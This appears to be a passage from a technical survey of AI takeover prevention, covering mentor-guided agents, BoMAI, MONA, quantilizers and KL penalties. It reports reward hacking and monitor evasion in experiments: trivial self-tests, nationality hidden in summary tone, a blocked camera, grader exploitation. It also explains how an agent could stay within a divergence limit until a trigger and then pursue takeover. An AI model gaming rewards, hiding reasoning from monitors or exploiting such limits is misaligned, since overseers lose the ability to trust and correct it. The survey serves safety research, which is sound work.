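The guarantee about unprecedented events implies the one about the mentor's actions. Cohen and Hutter let E be the event that someone takes an action to which the mentor gives zero probability. The mentor never triggers E, by definition, and the agent never triggers it first, so it never happens. This argument requires a fast enough program for deciding whether the mentor's probability is zero. The converse is false. A mentor might delete a security log once in a million opportunities. An agent that deletes it at the first opportunity takes an action the mentor might take, but it still causes an unprecedented event.

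Limiting the agent's probabilities to a fixed multiple of the mentor's also rules out actions the mentor would never take, because any multiple of zero is zero. If costs are never negative, it limits expected cost too. For example, if the mentor's expected cost is 0.001 and the multiple is 100, the agent's expected cost is at most 0.1. This limit doesn't imply the guarantee about unprecedented events, since the agent may still be the first to do something that the mentor does rarely.

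A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a fixed factor. Suppose a takeover has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the trusted policy, and the agent may diverge from that policy by at most ten bits. A takeover would give an observer about 100 bits of evidence that the agent, rather than the trusted policy, was acting. KL divergence is the average of this evidence over everything the agent might do, so the limit allows a takeover with a probability of about a tenth. It still rules out outcomes that are impossible under the trusted policy, whereas a limit on the difference between probabilities would let the probability of a takeover rise from zero to that limit.

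It matters which policy the proposition compares the agent with. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent and the trusted policy can both be close to an imitation of the trusted policy while the agent is infinitely far from the trusted policy itself. Suppose the trusted policy never takes some action, and both the imitation and the agent take it one time in a thousand. The agent then matches the imitation exactly, and the imitation is a good one by the usual measure, but the agent does something the trusted policy would never do.

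A more surprising gap appears in an example of Cohen and Hutter's, where a mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. They prove that their agent, however pessimistic, picks heads more than half the time in the long run. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99 percent sure that the coin is biased towards heads. E would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen with the agent. The guarantee about unprecedented events also applies to E, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably doesn't trigger it. Both results can hold only because the agent's choices bring the observer close to 99 percent certainty, and then the mentor probably flips the last head, an innocent action that completes the event. A takeover that builds up gradually could happen in the same way without violating the guarantee.

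The other two statements about motives only partly overlap. If nothing outside the episode is useful to the agent, it gains nothing by tampering through the outside world, but it might still gain by manipulating the operator in the room. Cohen and Hutter also derive a limited version of the "gains nothing" statement from pessimism. Their agent probably sees no benefit in causing any sufficiently simple event for the first time, which covers a first act of tampering but not a second.

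### Why the agent needs outside guidance

Three of the six statements mention a mentor or a trusted policy. The agent needs this help because it can't learn for itself what to avoid. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why with an example that has two actions. In one world, action *a* always earns a reward of 1, and action *b* leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 for ever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it chooses *a* first with probability *p*, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second. Any learning algorithm therefore has at least a one-half probability of falling into the trap in one of the two worlds.

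Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by judging the agent in each episode only against what was still possible when the episode began. The second approach resembles asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every computable environment the agent's value eventually approaches the best value available from its current position. This standard is weak because an agent already in a trap meets it by doing as well as it still can, yet Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that even this standard is dangerous.

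Suppose an agent keeps getting the chance to press a button, but presses it ten times and never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the eleventh press, which brings the maximum reward for ever. This environment is computable and fits everything the agent has seen. In it, the agent would pass up the best possible future at every opportunity, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An agent that is sure to become optimal in every environment therefore cannot stop at ten presses or any other number. The same reasoning applies to every computable plan of any finite length, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof assumes that the real environment never offers a future with close to the maximum reward for ever, but the result holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

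If the agent can cause an event with a probability of at least ε each time it tries a certain plan, the probability that the event has not happened after n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. So either the event happens or the opportunities to cause it run out. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated, as in the paper's title. The theorem also covers takeover, so the agent eventually takes over or permanently loses the chance. The assumption fails if a takeover would itself bring the maximum reward for ever, but the danger remains, because as long as a takeover was possible, the agent could approach the best available value only by pursuing it.

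This result does not apply to a Bayesian agent such as AIXI, because such an agent is not asymptotically optimal. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action reliably earns a reward of 0.5, and another may start to earn 1 at some unknown time. At first, trying the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, any later try would lower it to less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. The agent is cautious only because of its prior, and a different prior could lead it into a trap.

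Kosoy notes that for any task a person can do, people already have the missing knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. A mentor can pass it on by acting, without putting it into words. According to Cohen, Catt and Hutter, a mentor may even avoid some dangerous sequences of actions merely because they are complex and unfamiliar. Relying on a mentor lowers the performance target from doing as well as possible to doing at least as well as the mentor.

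### Safe eventually, or safe for life

An asymptotic guarantee means that the agent behaves well after some step, but it doesn't rule out an irreversible takeover before then. The sealed-room agent has a guarantee of this kind, because it has to learn that the outside world is useless to it. For the time before it learns this, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) argues only informally that an agent doesn't become reliably unambitious by accident, so the features responsible are probably at work throughout its life. Keeping the agent somewhere safe until the guarantee takes effect isn't a good plan either. Ebtekar and Cohen note that under a short-program prior, an agent's confidence that no future reward will ever be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function.

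It is more important for an agent to be safe from the start than competent from the start, because late competence is only disappointing, while an unsafe agent may cause a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter's results fit this difference well. Their agent matches its mentor's performance only in the limit, but its guarantee about unprecedented events holds for as long as the agent runs, with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as desired.

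*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that no guarantee of lifelong safety can hold with probability exactly 1. Even if an agent correctly learns from evidence what people value, some finite sequence of observations would convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny but positive chance that they write exactly this sequence. The argument does not rule out asymptotic safety, because over a long enough time the proportion of flipped bits settles at a low rate that a competent agent can allow for.

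This argument rules out very little. The essay treats the risk from cosmic rays as acceptable, and the argument doesn't exclude a lifelong guarantee that holds with probability just below 1. As a commenter notes beneath the essay, delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent hands doubtful choices to an advisor, already has a guarantee that is more than asymptotic, although so far only for environments with finitely many states. The argument is a useful reminder that theorems with no probability attached, such as Ebtekar and Cohen's, describe an algorithm that runs exactly as written.

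### The statements compared

| Statement | What designers must assume | Who supplies the safe example | When it holds | How a takeover could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the episode is useful | The room leaks nothing, and the agent comes to believe this | The room provides the safety; a mentor does the exploring | In the limit, with high probability | Early on, while the agent's world-model is wrong |
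| No unprecedented event before the mentor causes it | The agent considers a wide enough range of worlds, and the event is simple enough | A mentor on call | For life, with high probability or with certainty, depending on the design | The mentor unwittingly takes the last step, or a precedent already exists |
| No action the mentor would never take | The same, and a program can tell which actions these are | A mentor on call | As above | Through actions that the mentor takes very rarely |
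| Bad outcomes at most a fixed factor likelier | Designers know the trusted policy's probabilities, not just an imitation's | The trusted policy | Always, as a limit on probability | The trusted policy's own small risk, multiplied |
| No gain from tampering or avoiding shutdown | Designers have identified every form of both | Nobody | Always, if the agent's evaluation works as designed | For the sake of some other goal |
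| Expected cost under a limit | The cost measure registers a takeover and keeps working after it | Nobody; designers specify the cost | On average over possible histories | Rarely, late, or in a way that has no cost attached |

For a designer worried about takeover, the statement about unprecedented events is the most directly relevant, because takeover can itself be the event. It also places the strictest requirements on the mentor, who must neither cause the event nor set a precedent for the steps leading up to it. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their theorem does not rule out the agent building a successor that lacks its restraints. A mentor who then takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. Building a successor might count as an unprecedented event, but not if the mentors are engineers whose job is to train new models.

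## Limiting how far ahead the agent counts rewards

A takeover takes time, so it is worthless to an agent that stops counting rewards before the takeover pays off. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step. An attempted takeover earns nothing for the first 60 steps, and after that it earns 1 per step with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. In an episode of T steps, where T is at least 60 and there is no discounting,

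value of honest work = 0.8T

value of an attempt = 0.9(T − 60)

The attempt is worth more than honest work only when T is above 540. In an episode of 100 steps, honest work is worth 80 and the attempt 36. In an episode of 1,000 steps, honest work is worth 800 and the attempt 846. If the episode lasts 60 steps or fewer, the attempt is worth nothing, even if it is sure to succeed.

The threshold also depends on what the agent can do. If it needs only 10 steps to take control, the threshold falls to 90. If it is stuck on its task and expects no reward from honest work, a takeover attempt has a higher expected reward in any episode longer than the preparation time. A cautious designer would therefore make episodes shorter than the agent's fastest possible takeover, but that time is hard to estimate for an agent more capable than the designer.

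Discounting has a similar effect. If the interaction never ends and the other numbers stay the same, the attempt is worthwhile only when the discount factor γ is above 0.998. Unlike the end of an episode, though, discounting shrinks distant rewards without removing them.

A short episode doesn't help if the agent can seize its reward channel before the episode ends. The best-developed theoretical design therefore combines a short horizon with physical isolation.

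### Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence

This design is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, the sealed-room agent from the previous section. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter presented it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* at the AAAI conference in 2020. BoMAI's actions are short texts on a screen. The operator reads each one and types back a text and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button. The computer then gives a reward of 0 for every remaining step of the episode, and the door opens only after that.

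The computer has no connection to the outside world. An appendix proposes a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the chamber and another between the shells. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and if air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. According to the paper, a nation or a large company could afford this.

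At the start of each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks the single most probable world-model, given everything the agent has seen.
2. It calculates how much the agent would expect to learn if a human mentor chose the actions for this episode.
3. With a probability proportional to that amount, it hands the whole episode to the mentor, who is a different person from the operator.
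4. Otherwise, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward for this episode in the chosen world-model.

The probability of calling the mentor is

p = min(1, η · G)

where G is the expected information gain and η is a constant that the designer sets. G is the expected KL divergence of the agent's beliefs after a mentored episode from its present beliefs, both about the world and about how the mentor behaves. If η is 2 and the agent expects to learn 0.05 bits, the mentor takes over with a probability of one in ten.

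The performance theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses the agent considers, and that its prior has finite entropy, meaning a finite amount of uncertainty. Under these assumptions, the agent needs the mentor less and less:

expected value of (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …) ≤ η · H / (w(μ) · w(m))

Here H is the entropy of the prior, and w(μ) and w(m) are the prior weights of the true environment and the mentor's policy. The sum is finite because there is only a finite amount to learn, and the agent calls the mentor only when it expects to learn something. But the bound can be enormous: if the environment and the mentor's policy together take 100 bits to describe, dividing by their weights multiplies it by about 10³⁰. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent can eventually do without the mentor, but not that this will happen soon.

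The other main performance result is that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. This happens because its predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its world-model. According to the paper, BoMAI would probably go far beyond human level, for example by proposing groundbreaking cancer research after an operator gave it the relevant data, but no theorem shows this.

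### How the agent learns to ignore the outside world

The agent's experience can't rule out the dangerous world-model described earlier, in which the real reward is a number in the computer's memory that someone might alter after the episode. The prior therefore has to make this model unlikely.

It does so by penalising memory use. Each world-model is a program that can use only ℓ cells of memory during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, for some β between 0 and 1. If the rewards depend only on what happens in the room, the program can wait until between episodes to simulate the outside world. If they depend on what the operator does after leaving, the program has to simulate those events before it can output a reward, which should take extra memory. At β = 0.01, three extra cells reduce a program's prior weight by a factor of a million.

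The paper calls a world-model benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on the outside effects of the current episode's actions. The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model. It then states that

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0

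Designers can therefore make eventual safety as probable as they like by choosing a severe enough penalty. The agent's chosen model eventually becomes accurate, and a severe penalty probably stops the agent from choosing models that use more memory than the true one. By assumption, every accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one, so the chosen model must then be benign. BoMAI plans with only its most probable model, so dangerous models can keep some weight as long as none of them is the most probable.

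This argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. The researchers found that successful agents on a public leaderboard tended to use wider neural networks for larger environments. They acknowledge that this isn't a direct test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

The assumption also covers a very wide class of models. A model counts as accurate if it correctly predicts what follows from the agent's actual behaviour, even if it is wrong about actions the agent never takes. Such a model need not be benign, and it might save memory by leaving things out, in which case the penalty would favour it.

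A severe penalty also slows learning, because the true model needs memory too. If modeling the room takes 1,000 cells, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the true model's weight by a factor of roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and raises the bound on the mentor's involvement by about the same factor.

The guarantee is only asymptotic because the theorem doesn't set a time by which the agent will settle on a benign model, so designers have no date after which they know the agent is safe. The paper argues informally, but plausibly, that the agent is unlikely to be dangerous before then. The mentor can quickly teach the agent that it earns nothing more once the door opens, while an elaborate plan for the outside world requires detailed knowledge of a place the agent never observes directly.

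In their 2021 follow-up, Cohen and colleagues specified the prior completely. The original penalty counted only memory cells, but a program can also store information in its internal states. The new penalty is based on ℓ + log₂ S, where ℓ is the number of memory cells and S is the number of internal states, because doubling the states is equivalent to adding one cell. They also proved that this prior has finite entropy, as the performance theorems require.

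BoMAI still has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct, and the follow-up also proposes two variants to address this. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent earns a high reward if the operator makes accurate predictions about real events after talking to it. The safety guarantee remains asymptotic.

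An agent that doesn't care about the outside world also has no reason to protect it. For example, BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think this threat is weak because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room. A harmful answer that the operator believes and acts on is harder to defend against.

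### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

No computer can run BoMAI, but developers can shorten the horizon when they train a neural network. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind introduced Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which does this without making the network useless at long tasks. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a combination of steps that wouldn't earn it separately, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

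Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the network to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA trains it to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A is the approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action leads to. Developers cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the usual training algorithm. The method resembles ordinary training from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's individual replies.

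Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the overseer gives trivial tests and thorough tests the same score of 0.9. The program is likely to earn 1.0 against trivial tests and 0.6 against thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, which gives 1.9 for trivial tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA scores the test-writing step only on the overseer's 0.9, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are trivial.

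Farquhar and colleagues proved a theorem about these incentives using a causal diagram, which shows which quantities can influence which others. At each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards, which an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control. The MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The paper on BoMAI had already warned against relying too much on such diagrams, because an agent acts on what it has learned, which may differ from the diagram.

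### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments. In each comparison, both agents received the same supervision and differed only in how far ahead they counted rewards.

The first experiment used the programming task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. A language model checked whether the agent's tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The agent then earned a reward for passing its own tests. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was exploiting the missing check. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern held across ten runs of each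 method.

In the second experiment, the same language model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them from its summaries alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

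The agent with ordinary training exceeded this limit with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to the limit, and the swap made no difference to its performance.

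In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the ordinary agent still hid them. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, perhaps because of its earlier safety training. Factors other than a monitor's penalty can therefore lead a model to hide its reasoning.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera then detects the box and ends the episode. An agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and earn twice the reward. The main experiment used an exact planning method, which let the researchers vary the horizon. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, while MONA agents, with a horizon of one step, did not.

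The researchers also trained neural networks on this task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from their released data:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

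The results are encouraging, but the environments are small. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments to contain a tempting multi-step hack. They also built an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach agents to collude, but the agents never did so consistently, and the comparison was inconclusive.

### Who judges the long-term plan

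With MONA, the overseer looks ahead instead of the agent. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, with perfect training, the MONA agent becomes optimal if the overseer's approval equals each action's true long-term value under the best possible policy. Under the same assumption, they proved that if the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent can therefore do better than its overseer, but its long-term planning depends on how well the overseer can judge each step.

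Rough judgements can be enough. In Camera Dropbox, adding noise to the approval made one-step agents less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, agents with some longer horizons still performed well without hacking. A designer would have to find such a horizon without knowing in advance how many steps a hack takes.

The more serious danger is an approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using its reward as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model picked it up and earned more. Training had a horizon of one step, but the approval had brought the later reward back in. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

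| How the overseer decides what to approve | What the agent can still exploit |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | Mainly errors in the overseer's judgement; the agent learns only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Errors in judging plans that the overseer can understand but might not have devised |
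| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee that a hack will earn a high reward, and so raise the action's score |
| Finishes the task personally and uses the resulting reward | The agent can set up a hack and nudge the overseer into completing it |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | Everything, since this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

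Human overseers can't judge every step of a long training run, so developers would probably need a learned model of approval. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox with two classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything will rarely hack either, so the experiment doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

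MONA also doesn't protect against hacks that take a single step. The programming agent could, for example, write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. For a very capable agent, this limit might rule out long programs or persuasive documents. A single program could disable the grader before the grader scores it, and the agent would receive the benefit within its horizon.

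### Long-term aims from short-term training

BoMAI's horizon is part of its definition, since the algorithm adds up only the current episode's rewards. MONA limits the horizon only in the training algorithm, so the resulting network may still have longer-term aims. For example, developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. MONA also deliberately reinforces steps that serve long plans, so the network has to learn something about long-term consequences.

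A network could then pursue a long-term goal of its own while choosing the steps its overseer approves of. It would earn the same rewards as a network without such a goal, just as the reward seeker discussed earlier earns the same rewards as the honest worker. The goal might come from the text the model first learned to imitate, or from a character that developers gave it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that it won't happen. They also cite a 2020 essay in which Richard Ngo argues that a network trained myopically may still learn to optimise for something on its own. They did not look for hidden long-term aims in any of their three experiments.

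This objection matters for takeover, but a short training horizon is still useful. If a network happens to try the opening moves of a takeover, ordinary training reinforces them when they lead to more reward later in the episode. MONA reinforces them only if they earn reward or approval immediately, so a long-term aim would have to develop or persist for some other reason.

Some first steps toward a takeover may have that support, because getting money, access or an overseer's trust can also be useful for honest work. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent with a horizon longer than one step could find the set-up for a longer hack by accident, if the set-up happened to earn reward within the horizon. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search. They also construct a small example in which a one-step agent earns a total of 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. A longer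 horizon therefore doesn't always bring more long-term reward, which makes it hard to prove that a given horizon excludes a given class of hacks.

### The tasks that are lost

BoMAI can work only on tasks that the operator can reward before leaving the room. It could propose an experiment, and the operator could carry it out and report the result in a later episode. But the agent would choose the proposal that looked best to the operator at the time, because the experiment's result would come too late to affect the reward for the current episode. BoMAI also couldn't run a company or manage a power grid, since those jobs require acting on the outside world.

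MONA agents can act over many steps, but they have trouble learning strategies whose value only becomes clear afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took it for a blunder, so an expert overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In Go, discouraging such moves would only make the agent play worse, because winning is exactly what the designers want. In a task with a flawed reward, a baffling move that scores well could be either brilliant or a hack, and MONA avoids the hacks by giving up the brilliant moves too.

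For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually detect and correct. They recommended trying better monitoring first and reserving MONA for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. But they warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training. For example, an agent that earns money by sending ransomware might trigger a scanner for malicious code. Training the agent against the scanner could teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this unless the overseer thought compressing the code looked useful.

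## Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy

A short horizon can make a takeover worthless, but it also rules out work that needs long-term planning. Another approach is to limit how far the agent's behaviour can depart from a trusted policy, without shortening the horizon. Human demonstrators would hardly ever try to seize control, so an agent that must behave much like them should hardly ever try to either, however much reward it expects. Developers already use a version of this idea to train language models. How well it works depends on how they measure closeness and on whether the agent stays close to the demonstrators themselves or only to a model of them.

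### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take by their expected reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, giving more weight to actions the policy is more likely to take. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted policy, and as q approaches zero it comes closer to always taking the action with the highest expected reward among those the policy might take.

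Let τ(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them sum to one:

Q(a) = τ(a) / q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for all others

If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer counts only the part above it. Either way, Q(a) is at most τ(a)/q. Now let P(B | a) be the probability that action a leads to some outcome B. Then

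P(B under Q) = Σ Q(a) · P(B | a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a) · P(B | a) = P(B under τ) / q

At q = 0.01, no outcome becomes more than 100 times more likely than under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy starts a takeover once in a million choices, the quantilizer starts one at most once in 10,000, even if it ranks takeover highest. The same calculation limits the expected amount of any harm to 100 times what it is under the trusted policy, including harms that nobody thought to write down. No policy within this limit has a higher expected reward, because the quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

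An easy approximation is to draw 100 actions from the trusted policy and take the best one. This also makes no action more than 100 times as likely as under the trusted policy. It takes a lot of computation when q is tiny, since a q of one in a billion requires a billion draws.

This protection depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If that policy starts a takeover once in 100 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might start one every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, and when they face the same kind of choice repeatedly. Over repeated choices, the factors multiply, as explained earlier. For example, suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its trusted policy is equally likely to do either. The program can at most double the probability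 of any single trade, but its choices over a million trades can encode any computer program a million bits long.

A quantilizer would be safer if it chose among whole plans, but that search is much harder. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* presents an efficient algorithm for multi-step decisions, but it assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps. That assumption fails for a takeover made up of individually harmless steps.

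The limit on harm also doesn't protect benefits that the designers forgot to reward. Suppose a technician sometimes takes extra time to back up data, and the reward measures only speed. The fastest one percent of the technician's work probably includes no backups, so a quantilizer would stop making them. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits true performance into the explicit reward and an unstated part, and assumes that the unstated part averages at least −k in the demonstrations. If the unstated part can only lower performance, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. If the unstated part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

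Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. For example, he rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers had a higher true score than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only game of the three that the theorem covers. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

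### The KL penalty

When developers train language models with rewards, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy. The training objective is to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the model's policy, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

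Here y is a complete answer and R(y) is its reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.1, and the divergence is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The probability of an answer with a reward of 1 then rises by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0. A perfectly trained model would make no answer more than about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the base policy, which is the same kind of limit a quantilizer has. The limit disappears if rewards have no maximum.

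It also disappears if developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, as they often do. The penalty then acts as a limit on overall divergence, and the model can stay within that limit while making a few answers enormously more likely.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the penalty is mainly meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate. It cites an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues in which the measured reward was designed to track quality, but did so imperfectly, and quality eventually fell as the divergence grew. A penalty strong enough to prevent cheating may also prevent learning. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader in up to 49.8 percent of cases. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's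 accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards solutions where small changes to the network barely affect the reward, because the reward tends to be more accurate there.

### Close to the imitation, far from the person

The base policy of a language model is trained to predict human text, so a KL penalty keeps the model close to an imitation of people. As explained earlier, an agent can match the imitation exactly and still be infinitely far from the trusted policy, because the imitation may sometimes take an action that the trusted policy never takes. Training does little to prevent such mistakes, because it uses the divergence of the trusted policy from the imitation, which mostly penalises giving too little probability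 to things people do. If one in a thousand of the imitation's actions is something people never do, this adds only 0.0014 bits per choice to the divergence.

A careful imitator makes many such mistakes deliberately. When it is uncertain what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation, it gives some probability to many possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a reward maximiser can exploit this caution. Their imitator is a Bayesian model with a long record of trusted actions. It considers every program that might have produced those actions, and its prior favours short programs, as is usual. The agent must keep its total divergence from this imitator under a limit for its whole lifetime.

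Let E be an event that is easy to describe and has not yet happened. The main step of the proof goes as follows.

1. Take any program ν that the imitator considers as a model of the person. Write a second program, ν′, which behaves exactly like ν until E happens. After that, it searches for a policy whose value is above some target and follows that policy, π*.
2. The second program needs the code of the first, plus code to recognise E, compute the total reward and specify the target. The extra length is at most Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(target) + d bits. Here K means description length, U is the total reward and d is a small constant for things like the search procedure.
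3. Each extra bit halves a program's prior weight, so the weight of ν′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of ν.
4. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens. Training data therefore changes both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays the same however much data there is.
5. This holds for every ν, so the modified programs together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total belief. Once E happens, they all predict that the person will follow π*. If ξ is the imitator, then ξ(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π*(a) for every future sequence of actions a.
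6. Therefore log₂[π*(a)/ξ(a)] is at most Δ for every sequence. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity, so KL(π*‖ξ) ≤ Δ bits.

In nats, the limit is Δ · ln 2, or about 0.69Δ. The 2024 preprint prints it as Δ/log 2, which would be about 1.44Δ nats. That is still a correct upper limit, but twice as loose as the one the proof gives. (The target in the proof is also a slightly awkward number, the desired value multiplied by the probability of the history so far. Since the desired value can be anything below the maximum, there is some freedom to choose one that makes this number short to describe.)

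If Δ is 60, for example, switching to π* adds at most 60 bits of divergence, and from then on the agent can pursue reward almost as if there were no constraint. Averaged over a million tokens, that is 0.00006 bits per token, which a developer who watches only the average would hardly notice.

The switch is dangerous because the program can be as short as "find a plan with a high total reward", without describing a takeover. If taking control is the only way to get nearly the maximum reward permanently, and the agent is clever enough to see this, the search will find a takeover plan even if no demonstrator has ever behaved this way. Until E happens, the agent can copy the imitator exactly and keep all of its allowed divergence for later.

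More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their example is the clock reaching a particular step, such as step one trillion, which is short to describe and unprecedented until it arrives. This result somewhat overstates the problem, because the simplest unprecedented event still to come might lie far beyond the agent's lifetime. But new events don't have to be that simple to cause trouble, and they point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

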